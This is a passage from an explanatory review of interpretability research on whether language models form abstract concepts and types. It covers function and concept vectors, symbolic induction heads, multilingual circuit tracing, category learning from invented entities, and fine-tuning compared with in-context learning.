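If the probability of "dirty" rises from 2% to 20%, the effect is 0.18, and the head probably carries information about the task.

Representational similarity analysis tests invariance. The researcher records a head's output for many prompts and calculates the cosine for every pair of prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between these cosines and a list that marks which pairs share a concept:

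*score = ρ(cosine of each pair, 1 if the pair shares a concept and 0 if not)*

For example, a head scores well if its output for English opposites is more like its output for French opposites than like its output for English plurals.

Steering changes the activations during an ordinary run. The researcher adds a vector *v* to the activations *h* at the last token, with a chosen strength *α*, and measures the change in the probability of the expected word:

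*h ← h + α × v*

*change = P(sweet) after steering − P(sweet) before steering*

Adding a vector for "opposite of" while the model predicts a word to pair with "salty" should make "sweet" more likely. If it does, the later layers can respond to the vector. But the researcher chose how strongly to add the vector, so the result doesn't show that the model relies on it when running without the intervention.

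### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka and colleagues used all three methods on the same seven relational concepts: opposites, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. They tested each concept in three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French and English multiple choice), with 50 prompts per combination and 1,050 in total. They ran the prompts on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5.

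They then built two vectors from each prompt. The function vector sums the outputs of the heads that do most to produce the answer, as measured by their patching effects. The concept vector sums the outputs of the heads that represent a relation most consistently across formats, as measured by their similarity scores.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped by question format. Within a format, their average cosine similarity was 0.90, even though the prompts covered different relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The grouping remained when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter, so it was not simply due to the type of answer. The concept vectors grouped by relation, but their average cosine similarity within a format was 0.55, so they still carried some information about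 the format.

The top five heads of the two kinds did not overlap in any of the four models. This is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because two random sets of five would almost never overlap in a model as large as Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads. Among the top 100 heads of each kind in that model, six appeared in both sets, compared with about two expected by chance. In the 8B model, 28 did, compared with about 10. The heads with the most influence are mostly not the ones with the most invariant representations, but the two groups partly overlap.

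To check whether patching within one format favours heads tied to that format, the researchers also copied activations between formats in all six directions, for example from multiple choice into open-ended English. In every direction, the five most influential heads included at least one of the original function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. However, patching into multiple-choice prompts had very little effect, at most 0.02, so those two comparisons provide little evidence about which heads matter.

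### What happened to "salty"

The steering experiment used prompts that mixed two relations. In the main example, some word pairs were English opposites and others were English-to-French translations, and the last word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to "sa", the start of a French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added vectors for "opposite of" taken from prompts in each format. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability.

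| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), the starts of French opposites | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector carried the prompt format as well as the relation. The one taken from French prompts led the model towards a French opposite, and the one taken from multiple-choice prompts led it to begin its answer with a bracket, as it would before an option's letter. The concept vector had much the same effect whichever format it came from.

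In a further test, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the *French* translation almost as much as those from French prompts did, so they seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language. By contrast, when a concept vector from English prompts was added to mixed prompts whose opposites were Spanish, such as "norte" and "sur", the model produced a Spanish opposite. The vector apparently carried "opposite", and the model took the language from the rest of the prompt.

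Concept vectors had smaller effects overall, though, and worked best when added at 10 or 15 times their original strength. In the 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 70B with no examples in the prompt. Function vectors produced the right answer about 58% of the time, compared with 2% for concept vectors. So a concept vector can strengthen a task that the model has already picked up from examples in the prompt, but it rarely gets the model to do the task without them.

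Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept-vector heads might detect which relation is present and pass it to the function-vector heads, which apply it. Or the two sets of heads might work independently, with the concept-vector heads as a backup. Patching one head at a time could miss either arrangement. If five heads all carry the relation, restoring one may change very little, even if the model depends on the five together.

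A representation can also be accurate but have few connections to the parts of the model that produce the answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model's behaviour. That would help explain why an invariant representation can have little influence, although nobody has yet checked this for concept vectors. The similarity scores also favoured heads that represent all seven relations, so a head that represents only opposites could have been missed.

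### A right concept with a wrong answer, and no shared "next"

Some of the model's mistakes also suggest that it can hold a concept without using it. In the 2025 study, 132 of its 300 open-ended answers about opposites, categories and translations were wrong, but Opiełka and colleagues found that the concept vector sometimes still matched the right relation. For instance, the model might represent the task as finding opposites and then give a word that isn't an opposite. It may still have used the concept in some of these cases, but not known the opposite of that word, or given a valid opposite when the researchers accepted only a different one.

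The same study looked for concepts of "previous" and "next" but found neither. Some prompts used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday" or "seven → eight". Others showed a row of words or letters with a star among them and asked for the item just before or after the star. If the model had one concept of "next", its representation should have been similar across all these prompts. The highest similarity score of any head was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for opposites, categories and translation. The representations of the prompts grouped by the kind of list or by whether the items were words or letters.

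Llama 3.1 70B could still do the tasks, with 98% accuracy on the familiar lists and 62% on the rows with a star, but it may have used a separate method for each. The researchers argue that using separate methods hurts generalisation, and they tested this with letter puzzles. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj", but the answer changes if the prompt defines an alphabet in a different order. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with a slightly shuffled one and zero with a heavily shuffled one. There were only 20 prompts per alphabet, so the first drop is from seven right answers to two. The model did poorly even with the normal alphabet, so the lack of a shared concept may not be its main difficulty.

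The negative result has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Their methods look for representations that point in a consistent direction, so they could miss a concept stored in a more complicated way. Such methods can also favour simple features over complex ones that the model has learned equally well. The researchers tested only two models, both from the Llama 3.1 family. The tasks also differ in more than wording, because "Monday → Tuesday" requires the model to remember a list, while the star puzzle requires it to copy an item from the prompt. Translating a question about opposites changes the task much less.

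### Variables for meaningless tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reached a much more positive conclusion about abstraction in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models patterns made of random tokens. One prompt contained "iac ilege iac", then "ptest yi ptest", and then the unfinished "ks ixe". The rule is ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". Under the other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second, so the answer would be "ixe".

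Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer 95% of the time after two examples. It can't have relied on associations between the tokens, because they were random and no two examples in a prompt shared any. Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, which work in sequence:

1. **From tokens to variables.** In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. At the second "iac", they attend to the first "iac" and pass on its position, not its identity. This marks the token as an A.
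2. **From variables to a prediction.** In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back from the end of the prompt to the third item of each example. Both are As, so these heads predict another A.
3. **From the variable back to a token.** In the later layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills the role of A in the unfinished example, which is "ks".

The variables resemble the empty slots in a class in programming, because A can stand for any token. The second step makes the same prediction whether the unfinished example starts with "ks" or any other token.

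To distinguish activations that represent variables from those that represent tokens, the researchers copied activations into the ABA prompt from two other prompts. One had the opposite rule but the same correct answer, and the other had the same rule but a different correct answer.

| Copied from | Its own answer | New answer if the activations carry a variable | New answer if they carry a token |
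|---|---|---|---|
| "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks" (ABB) | ks | ixe | ks, so no change |
| "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest", "ixe ks" (ABA) | ixe | ks, so no change | ixe |

In the first row, the activations from the other prompt carry "B" as the variable and "ks" as the token. If they change the answer to "ixe", they must have passed on the variable, because the token was "ks" all along. The second row reverses this. The researchers measured the size of each effect using the model's raw scores for the two tokens:

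*effect = (score of ixe − score of ks) after patching − (score of ixe − score of ks) before patching*

Variables had an effect in the early layers, at the third item of each example, and in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt. Tokens had an effect in later layers. The three-step account predicts this order.

Turning off the most influential heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When the researchers turned off the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the influential heads, though turning off many heads at once could also disrupt other processes that the task needs.

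The outputs of the first two groups of heads still contained some information about the particular tokens, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. But a simple decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was right more than 98% of the time on entirely new ones. Part of each output therefore represented the rule in the same way regardless of the tokens.

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. The nine from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families had all three groups of heads and were almost perfect after ten examples. Four versions of GPT-2, an older model, did poorly and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) finds similar heads in a model trained for the purpose, which lets researchers study the training conditions that produce them.

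Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and the newer Qwen 3-4B. Wessel copied the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In some trials the two prompts shared tokens, and in others they shared only the rule. Llama reached 83% accuracy on ABA either way. When the prompts shared only the rule, copying had about two-thirds of its full effect on ABA in Gemma and about half in Qwen. In Llama, these heads therefore carry a rule that causally affects its answers and doesn't depend on the specific tokens, while in Gemma and Qwen the rule is partly tied to the tokens.

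A variable such as A describes only a token's place in a pattern, so it is a much less informative concept than "conveyor". If we know that unit 5 is a conveyor, we can predict a good deal about how it will behave. The experiments show that models can treat arbitrary things as members of a general category, but not that they attach properties to the category and apply them to its members.

### Why one study finds abstraction in use and the other doesn't

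The two results look contradictory partly because they involve many of the same heads. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between each head's score as a symbolic induction head and its contribution to function vectors, so the heads that carry abstract variables are essentially the heads that make function vectors. Wessel confirmed the connection by adding a function vector to Gemma prompts that contained no examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when the retrieval heads were off. Yet Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors are tied to the format.

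| | Yang and colleagues | Opiełka and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether the third item repeats the first or second | Seven relations between words |
| What changes | The tokens | The words, the language and the form of the question |
| What stays the same | The layout of the prompt | Only the relation |
| Main test of abstraction | Patching, and a decoder tested on new tokens | Cosine similarity between whole vectors |
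| Heads that drive the answer | Carry mostly abstract variables | Carry the relation mixed with the format |

The task explains much of the difference. Every prompt in the ABA experiment had the same layout, with a caret symbol between items and a line break after each example. In the definition's terms, *T* included changes of token but not of format. Opiełka and colleagues also found that function vectors represent relations reliably within one format. A head could pass both tests by representing "repeat the first item, in a list with carets" for one task and "opposite, in a multiple-choice question" for the other.

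The choice of measure also matters. Suppose a head's output is the sum of a relation part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, and that different relations and formats are all perpendicular to one another. The outputs for multiple-choice opposites and open-ended opposites would then have a cosine of 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, even though they contain exactly the same representation of "opposite". Two different relations in the same format would have a cosine of 0.9, which happens to equal the average that the researchers found for function vectors. A decoder that used only the "opposite" part would find it in both formats.

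Opiełka and colleagues considered this possibility and examined three heads that were influential in all three formats. These heads separated the relations within multiple choice, but their outputs for the same relation in multiple-choice and open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular. They argue that cosine similarity should have detected a shared part, but in the worked example the similarity to detect is only 0.1. Training a decoder on open-ended prompts and testing it on multiple-choice ones would be a more sensitive test, and is close to what Yang and colleagues did with tokens.

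The kind of concept probably matters too. A model can tell from the prompt alone whether two tokens are the same, but to find the opposite of "salty" it also needs knowledge from training. Yang and colleagues extended their analysis to verbal analogies based on synonyms and opposites, and found the same three stages. However, the heads involved overlapped less between these relations than between the ABA and ABB rules, and some of the correlations were negative. The model may therefore follow a general procedure but use many specialised heads to carry it out.

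Letter puzzles show that sharing a procedure is different from sharing a concept. Yang and colleagues found the three stages in puzzles where a letter changes to the next or the previous one. Their result is compatible with the other study's failure to find a single representation of "next", because that study looked across several kinds of puzzle and theirs looked within one. A model could use one abstract variable for the next letter in the alphabet and another for the next day of the week.

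Nobody seems to have directly compared formats by presenting the ABA task as a list with carets, as a multiple-choice question and as an ordinary sentence, then patching the symbolic induction heads between the three formats. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) at least treats invariance as a separate claim, which neither an intervention's success nor its success on a second set of data establishes.

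When a plant uses a model, good results in one format may not carry over to another. If the model learns to answer questions about conveyors mainly through format-specific heads, multiple-choice tests will be less useful for predicting how it will handle a technician's free-form report. This is an inference from experiments on word relations, and nobody has tested it with questions about machines.

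### Opposites in several languages

In 2025, Anthropic used a different method, circuit tracing, to study the same relation in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Circuit tracing breaks activations into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and then follows how each feature influences later ones. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated in all three languages. Together they triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

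To test this, the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of hot, again in the language of the question. They could also change the language of the answer without changing the question's meaning. In these tests, the shared representations affected the answer, although the researchers had to activate the synonym features at about six times their normal strength.

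Even in this case, a feature could be active without having much influence. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagram for every language. English also had a special role, since many of the shared features for "large" were more strongly connected to the English word than to its translations. The features for "opposite" seemed to work partly by changing which positions the attention heads attended to, which the method did not track.

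This result conflicts with the work on function vectors less than it first appears to, because the three Claude prompts differed in language but not in form. In the 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues, function vectors for one relation were also similar across languages when the questions were open-ended, but the similarity disappeared with multiple choice. Repeating the Claude experiment with multiple-choice questions would show whether the same features still drive the answer.

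Larger models may share more features between languages. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of the Claude work, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The length of the text matters too. In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that English and French versions of a paragraph shared more features in their last sentences than in their first. Unrelated paragraphs shared fewer in their last sentences, which suggests that the extra overlap came from the meaning and not from features that become active later in any text. A model may therefore represent unit 5 more abstractly after two pages about it than after a single line.

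English does not seem to be necessary for a shared representation. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in different proportions, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another on the other four languages alone. For each feature, they calculated how evenly its activity was spread across the languages:

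*H = −Σ p log p*

Here *p* is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in one language, and the sum is over all five languages. After rescaling, a feature that fires only on German scores 0, and one that fires equally on all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. Llama-3.2-1B and the model that had never seen English showed the same pattern, but a four-layer model did not. A high score alone doesn't show that a feature represents a concept, since a feature that fired on commas in every language would also score close to 1. The researchers therefore traced individual sentences too, and found groups of features in the middle layers that responded to related meanings in several languages. They could also suppress one language and substitute another by changing a small set of language features in the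 final layers.

Some of the newest work looks for categories directly. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts containing up to 12 examples from two labelled classes. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The study describes heads that are in effect "induction heads keyed on a class", which find examples of the same class and retrieve their label. If the examples were descriptions of conveyors and lifts, such heads could connect unit 5 with the other conveyors even though its description used different words. The task is still simple, because there are only two classes and the examples in the prompt are already sorted into them.

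## When does training on instances produce a type?

Most of the models described so far had already been trained when researchers tested them. If one of them treats conveyors as a type, it may have formed that type from many particular conveyors or learned it from sentences explaining what conveyors do. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers control what a model reads about invented things during training and test what it learns.

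### A theory of how categories form

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how a very simple network learns categories. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying, using two layers of weights:

*predicted properties = W₂ × W₁ × item*

Training presents one item at a time and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. No item in the data is labelled as an animal or a plant.

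In a slightly extended version of their example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The canary and the salmon move, the oak and the rose have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits this table of items and properties into patterns. One covers what all four items share, another separates animals from plants, and two more distinguish the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Each pattern has a strength *s*, which is larger when the pattern explains more of the table. Here the strengths are about 2.6, 1.7, 1 and 1, in that order.

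Saxe and colleagues show that the time the network needs to learn a pattern is roughly:

*time = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)*

where *τ* depends on the learning rate and *ε* is the tiny strength that a pattern has before training. The network therefore learns strong patterns first. It can tell animals from plants in about 60% of the time it needs to tell a canary from a salmon.

Between those two points, the network over-generalises by treating the canary and the salmon as the same animal. Its prediction that a salmon can fly climbs towards 0.5, where 1 means yes and 0 means no, then falls back to 0 once the network learns to tell them apart. Children make similar mistakes, such as believing that worms have bones. A network with only one layer of weights never makes this mistake, because it learns all the patterns at nearly the same time.

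The theory also predicts property induction. Suppose the network learns that the canary has some new property. It extends the property to the salmon with a strength of:

*[h(canary) · h(salmon)] / [h(canary) · h(canary)]*

where *h* is the network's internal representation of an item. In the example, a network that knows only the difference between animals and plants extends the property to the salmon at full strength, 1, and to the oak at about 0.2. A fully trained network extends it to the salmon at 0.37 and to the oak at 0.14. The salmon always gets more of the property than the oak does, but both get less as the network learns to tell items apart.

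A category can also be too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as:

*C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × (K₁ × K₂) / √(N₁ × N₂)*

*K₁* of the *N₁* items belong to the category, and they tend to share *K₂* of the *N₂* features. A member has each shared feature with probability *p*, and any other pairing of item and feature occurs with probability *q*. If *C* is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category.

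Suppose a company's records cover 1,000 machines and 1,600 features. Conveyors always have the features that define them, and all other pairings of machine and feature occur half the time. With 40 conveyors and 40 defining features, *C* is about 1.26, so the network learns the type. With 30 of each, *C* is about 0.71, and the network learns no conveyor type even though all 30 conveyors are in its training data.

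### Eight invented entities

These results apply to a network with no attention and no text. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether real language models behave similarly, using the invented entities "bisder" and "ruper" and their six relatives. The experiment had five steps:

1. **Build a tree.** The researchers arranged the eight entities in four pairs, and the pairs in two halves. Each entity inherited two properties from its pair, two from its half and two from the whole tree. Members of a pair therefore shared six properties, other entities in the same half shared four, and the rest shared two.
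2. **Turn it into text.** They stated each fact using one of 30 sentence patterns, such as "Research confirms that", followed by an entity and its property. No sentence named a category.
3. **Mix it into pre-training.** They took partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and continued their training on ordinary text. For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch contained invented facts, which came to 2% to 4% of the tokens. Another 5,000 steps used ordinary text alone.
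4. **Add controls.** Besides bisder's "chubbles bragely", the six entities outside the pair each had a control property of their own, such as "chubbles rourly". Ruper had none.
5. **Score ruper.** The researchers compared bisder's property with the six controls, using 12 sentence patterns, ten of which had not appeared in training.

They summarised the comparison as the induction advantage:

*advantage = average of [log p(bisder's property | ruper) − average log p(control property | ruper)]*

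The outer average is over the sentence patterns. An advantage of 0.7 means that, for ruper, the model gives bisder's property about twice the probability of a typical control. The competing properties used the same verb, so the comparison was in effect between "bragely" and the other adverbs after "ruper chubbles". Scoring only the adverb made the results more stable, because some invented names resembled real words, such as "cokol", which is close to the Czech word for falcon.

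The models learned the taught fact about bisder best. They also had an advantage for ruper, which disappeared without the shared properties. This shows that they had formed something like a category from ordinary next-word prediction, without anyone naming it or rewarding them for using it.

A clustering program also recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B's activations and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M's, but it could not do so before the models were trained on the invented facts. The program always produces a balanced tree, so its shape was guaranteed. But there are 315 ways to arrange eight entities in such a tree, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance, even though each published tree comes from a single run.

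In this experiment, the categories lasted no longer than the facts. Once training continued without the invented facts, both the taught facts and the induction advantage faded within a few hundred steps. A person's general concept can outlast the details it came from, as when someone forgets every conveyor they worked with but still knows what conveyors do.

Models that had more pre-training before training on the invented entities generally formed stronger categories from the same data. Earlier training therefore seems to help a model form new types, even if the earlier text is unrelated to them.

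### Replacing one grouping with another

Real categories change, for instance when a company reclassifies its machines. Sobotka and colleagues taught models one tree and then a second that grouped the same names differently. The models gradually lost the first grouping. They also learned the second less well than models that had the same amount of training on it but had never learned the first. Traces of the old categories apparently interfered with the new ones.

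Prompts changed the models' behaviour more easily. The researchers trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties only, then introduced the other properties in the prompt. After a few repetitions, both models extended a new property mainly to the entity's sibling, so a type learned in training shaped how they used new information. When the prompt implied a different grouping, the models eventually followed the prompt. A company that has reorganised its machines may therefore do better to describe the new grouping in the prompt than to rely on further training, although the experiments did not compare the two directly.

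The invented tree was small, balanced and free of exceptions, so it contained nothing like a gravity conveyor, which has no motor. It also appeared in every batch, far more often than a rare machine would in real text. When the researchers added the facts less often, the models failed to learn even the facts. In a check on Pythia 160M, the researchers kept four invented sequences per batch but made the batch 32 times larger, which cut the invented share of the text to about 0.1%. The model still favoured the sibling's property, but it learned more slowly and assigned lower probabilities.

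### How varied the examples have to be

Sobotka and colleagues mostly kept the invented data the same and varied the models, whereas Li and Webb, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the data. They trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns that researchers had used to find abstract variables in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt had just one complete example before the unfinished one.

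To check whether a model had a reusable concept of the roles A and B, Li and Webb swapped one role for the other inside the model. They averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA examples, where that word is an A, and over many ABB examples, where it is a B. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activations at that word in every layer:

*activation ← activation − average for A + average for B*

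The words in the prompt stayed the same. If the model's answer depends on an abstract role, it should now give the ABB answer. The flip rate is the share of prompts where it gives that answer.

| What the researchers varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
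| Share of words tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The model trained on 200 prompts memorised them and failed on new ones. The failure was harder to see when words were tied to roles. In the extreme case, half the words appeared only as A and the rest only as B, so a model could answer by remembering each word's role. Models trained this way scored almost perfectly on new prompts that kept the same roles. When the researchers reversed the roles, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with a much larger vocabulary still answered correctly.

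Factory records could easily have the same weakness. Suppose C3 is always the conveyor that jams and R1 is always the machine that stops. A model can then predict every record from the names. A test on a plant where the machines have different roles would reveal the problem, but a test on next month's records from the same plant would not.

The number of different words also mattered more than the number of examples. Two million prompts built from 50 words gave a flip rate of 0%, while 100,000 prompts built from 10,000 words gave 100%. This fits Kemp and colleagues' prediction about the value of drawing a few marbles from each of many bags.

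Some of the comparisons in the table change more than one thing at once. The ten rules applied to patterns of five words and the two rules to patterns of three, so the patterns became longer as well as more numerous. The experiment that tied words to roles also appears to have used 100 words. Its runs without any ties had a flip rate of 98%, while the plain test with 100 words gave 5%. The role experiment used 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million, and the researchers may have measured the flip rate at a different stage.

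Li and Webb usually measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 words, models reached that accuracy by using statistics about particular words, but the flip rate rose sharply when training continued far beyond that point. A low flip rate can therefore mean that a model has not yet formed the abstract roles, even though its accuracy has stopped improving.

The design of the network made little difference to the flip rate. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer, the standard design for language models, that seemed useful for abstraction. Two of the altered versions reached a flip rate of 100% and the third about 90%. A plain network with no attention also reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 steps to solve the task instead of 20,000. They found a similar pattern in a second task, in which a model reads "Alice friendly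 Bob tall Bob" and should answer "tall". When every word was tied to one role, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%.

These small models identified a word's role in a similar way to Llama 3.1 70B, but applied the rule by a different method. The results show what kind of data stops a model from relying on names, but not how much variety a model needs to learn a type with many properties and exceptions, such as "conveyor".

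### Do larger models memorise instead?

Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models formed weaker categories from the same data. In the Pythia family, the 70-million-parameter model had the largest induction advantage, and OLMo 2 1B had a larger one than OLMo 2 7B. The researchers suggest that large models memorise each fact so quickly that training puts little pressure on them to learn what the entities have in common.

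The explanation has to be about speed, because storage space is unlikely to be the limit. The eight entities have only 48 shared facts between them, which even the smallest model could store. If a model can reduce its error quickly by learning "ruper" as a separate case, training puts less pressure on it to learn "ruper" as a member of a group.

The researchers tested this by comparing how fast the Pythia models learned. The larger ones memorised the taught facts faster and had a smaller induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps, as the hypothesis predicts, but model size could produce both trends without one causing the other. Each model also kept the learning rate of its original training run, and developers usually train smaller models at higher rates. A higher rate might favour shared structure, although it would not explain why the larger models memorised faster.

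The theory of Saxe and colleagues suggests another explanation. A network extends new properties less widely as it learns to tell items apart, so the larger models might be further along in this process. That would not necessarily be a fault, since only bisder ever "chubbles bragely" in the training data. But two results do not fit this explanation well. The induction advantage grew with more exposure during the models' training, and larger models were already behind in the first 1,000 steps.

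Li and Webb provide better support for the memorisation hypothesis. They compared a model of 86 million parameters with one of about half a million on the task with 50 words, using the same peak learning rate. When the small model's accuracy levelled off, its flip rate was already 96.2%. The large model had learned a shortcut that the small model apparently could not use, so it reached high accuracy much earlier, but with a flip rate of 0%.

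The large model did form the abstract roles, but only after about 6.5 times as many steps as it had needed to become accurate, so size delayed the abstraction without preventing it. Sobotka and colleagues added their facts for only 5,000 steps, so their larger models might also have caught up with more exposure. They acknowledge that developers normally increase data along with size. A more direct test would compare models of different sizes once they have memorised the facts equally well, using a taxonomy of thousands of entities so that learning each one separately would take much longer.

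### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A company can teach a model about its machines by fine-tuning it on the company's documents or by putting the documents in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using the same information, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

One test used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. The fine-tuning data gave her name before her description, and the test gave the description and asked the model to choose her name from four options. The model was almost always right when the data was in its prompt, but almost never right after fine-tuning. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always chose the names of other celebrities, whose descriptions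 had come before their names in training.

The researchers tested categories more directly with a second dataset. They took a real hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. A model might read that gruds are a type of abme and that abmes are rony, which stand for "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". It should then infer that gruds are rony. The wrong options were properties of other things in the dataset, so the model could not succeed by picking a familiar word.

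The model usually did better with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, but the gap was smaller than with the celebrities. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because facts such as "eagles have wings" gave the model another way to connect eagles to birds. This suggests that a fact is easier to reuse when it is one of many related facts.

The hardest questions were about held-out categories, for which the documents gave only the parent category. This is the same as being told that C5 is a conveyor and having to work out the rest. Both methods did poorly, and putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped. However, the prompt included only about one in eight documents to limit its length, so it may have left out the one fact the model needed for some held-out categories.

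Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by adding model-generated inferences to the training data. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to write down what follows from each document when it is read alongside all the others. On the celebrity data, this raised accuracy to about the level reached with the documents in the prompt. On the hierarchy, it often exceeded that level. Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences helped further, perhaps because a model learns less from a sentence when the text before it already reveals the answer.

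For a plant, the method would combine "C3 is a conveyor" and "conveyors move items along a fixed path" into a new training sentence, such as "C3 moves items along a fixed path". This is useful, but it partly replaces type-level learning with more instance-level facts. If the plant installs a new conveyor, C5, after training, the model has no such sentence for it and must make the inference itself. A fair test of the method would therefore add new members of the type after fine-tuning.

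Prompts have weaknesses too. The model's accuracy on the celebrity test fell substantially when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words. On some questions, including those that required combining two facts, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The extra training sentences helped both sizes of model.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

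In the tests by Lampinen and colleagues, the documents stated the facts outright. *Connecting the Dots*, an earlier study by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), tested whether a model could infer something that no single document contains. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between places with names such as "City 50337" and known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance identified the place.

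The training data gave distances for five cities identified only by number, such as City 50337 for Paris, with about 5,000 statements about each. When later asked for a city's real name, with none of the distances in the prompt, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about the city's country or local food, which the training data never mentioned.

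In other experiments, models that had seen individual inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name could often write its definition, such as *x* + 14, or calculate an input from an output. Models trained on single coin flips picked up small differences in how biased the coins were. A learner needs at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from a GPT-3.5 model's probabilities which of the two coins it had trained on.

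These models combined evidence from many examples, but mostly to identify something they had already learned. GPT-3.5 had been trained on text about Paris and about adding 14 before it was trained on examples containing "City 50337". The equivalent in a plant is working out from scattered records that unit 5 is a conveyor. Forming a type for stations that nobody has described, such as D1 to D3, is a different task.

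Lampinen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a procedure they call a "derivatoid", which transforms a mathematical expression by made-up rules. Models saw some combinations of rules and were then tested on others. They scored about as well on the new combinations as on new examples of the old ones. This is a promising sign that a model can learn the parts of a new procedure separately, but the scores measured how closely an answer's text matched the correct one, so partly wrong answers also earned credit.

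The two studies differ on whether fine-tuning works better than putting the examples in the prompt. It did in the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, but there GPT-3.5 had to infer a hidden value from at most 200 examples in its prompt, without writing out its reasoning, while fine-tuning used thousands. In the other study, the model only had to connect a few stated facts. Fine-tuning may be better for gathering weak evidence from many instances, and prompting for combining facts that are already stated. GPT-4 did better with prompts in preliminary tests, so some of the gap was due to the model.

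GPT-4 also beat GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden facts after the same fine-tuning, on all four tasks used to compare them. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models form weaker categories, but the two models may differ in much more than size. They may differ in pre-training, for example, and Sobotka and colleagues found that more pre-training helps. The tasks also differ, because no document contains the hidden facts, which makes it difficult to reach the answer by memorising.

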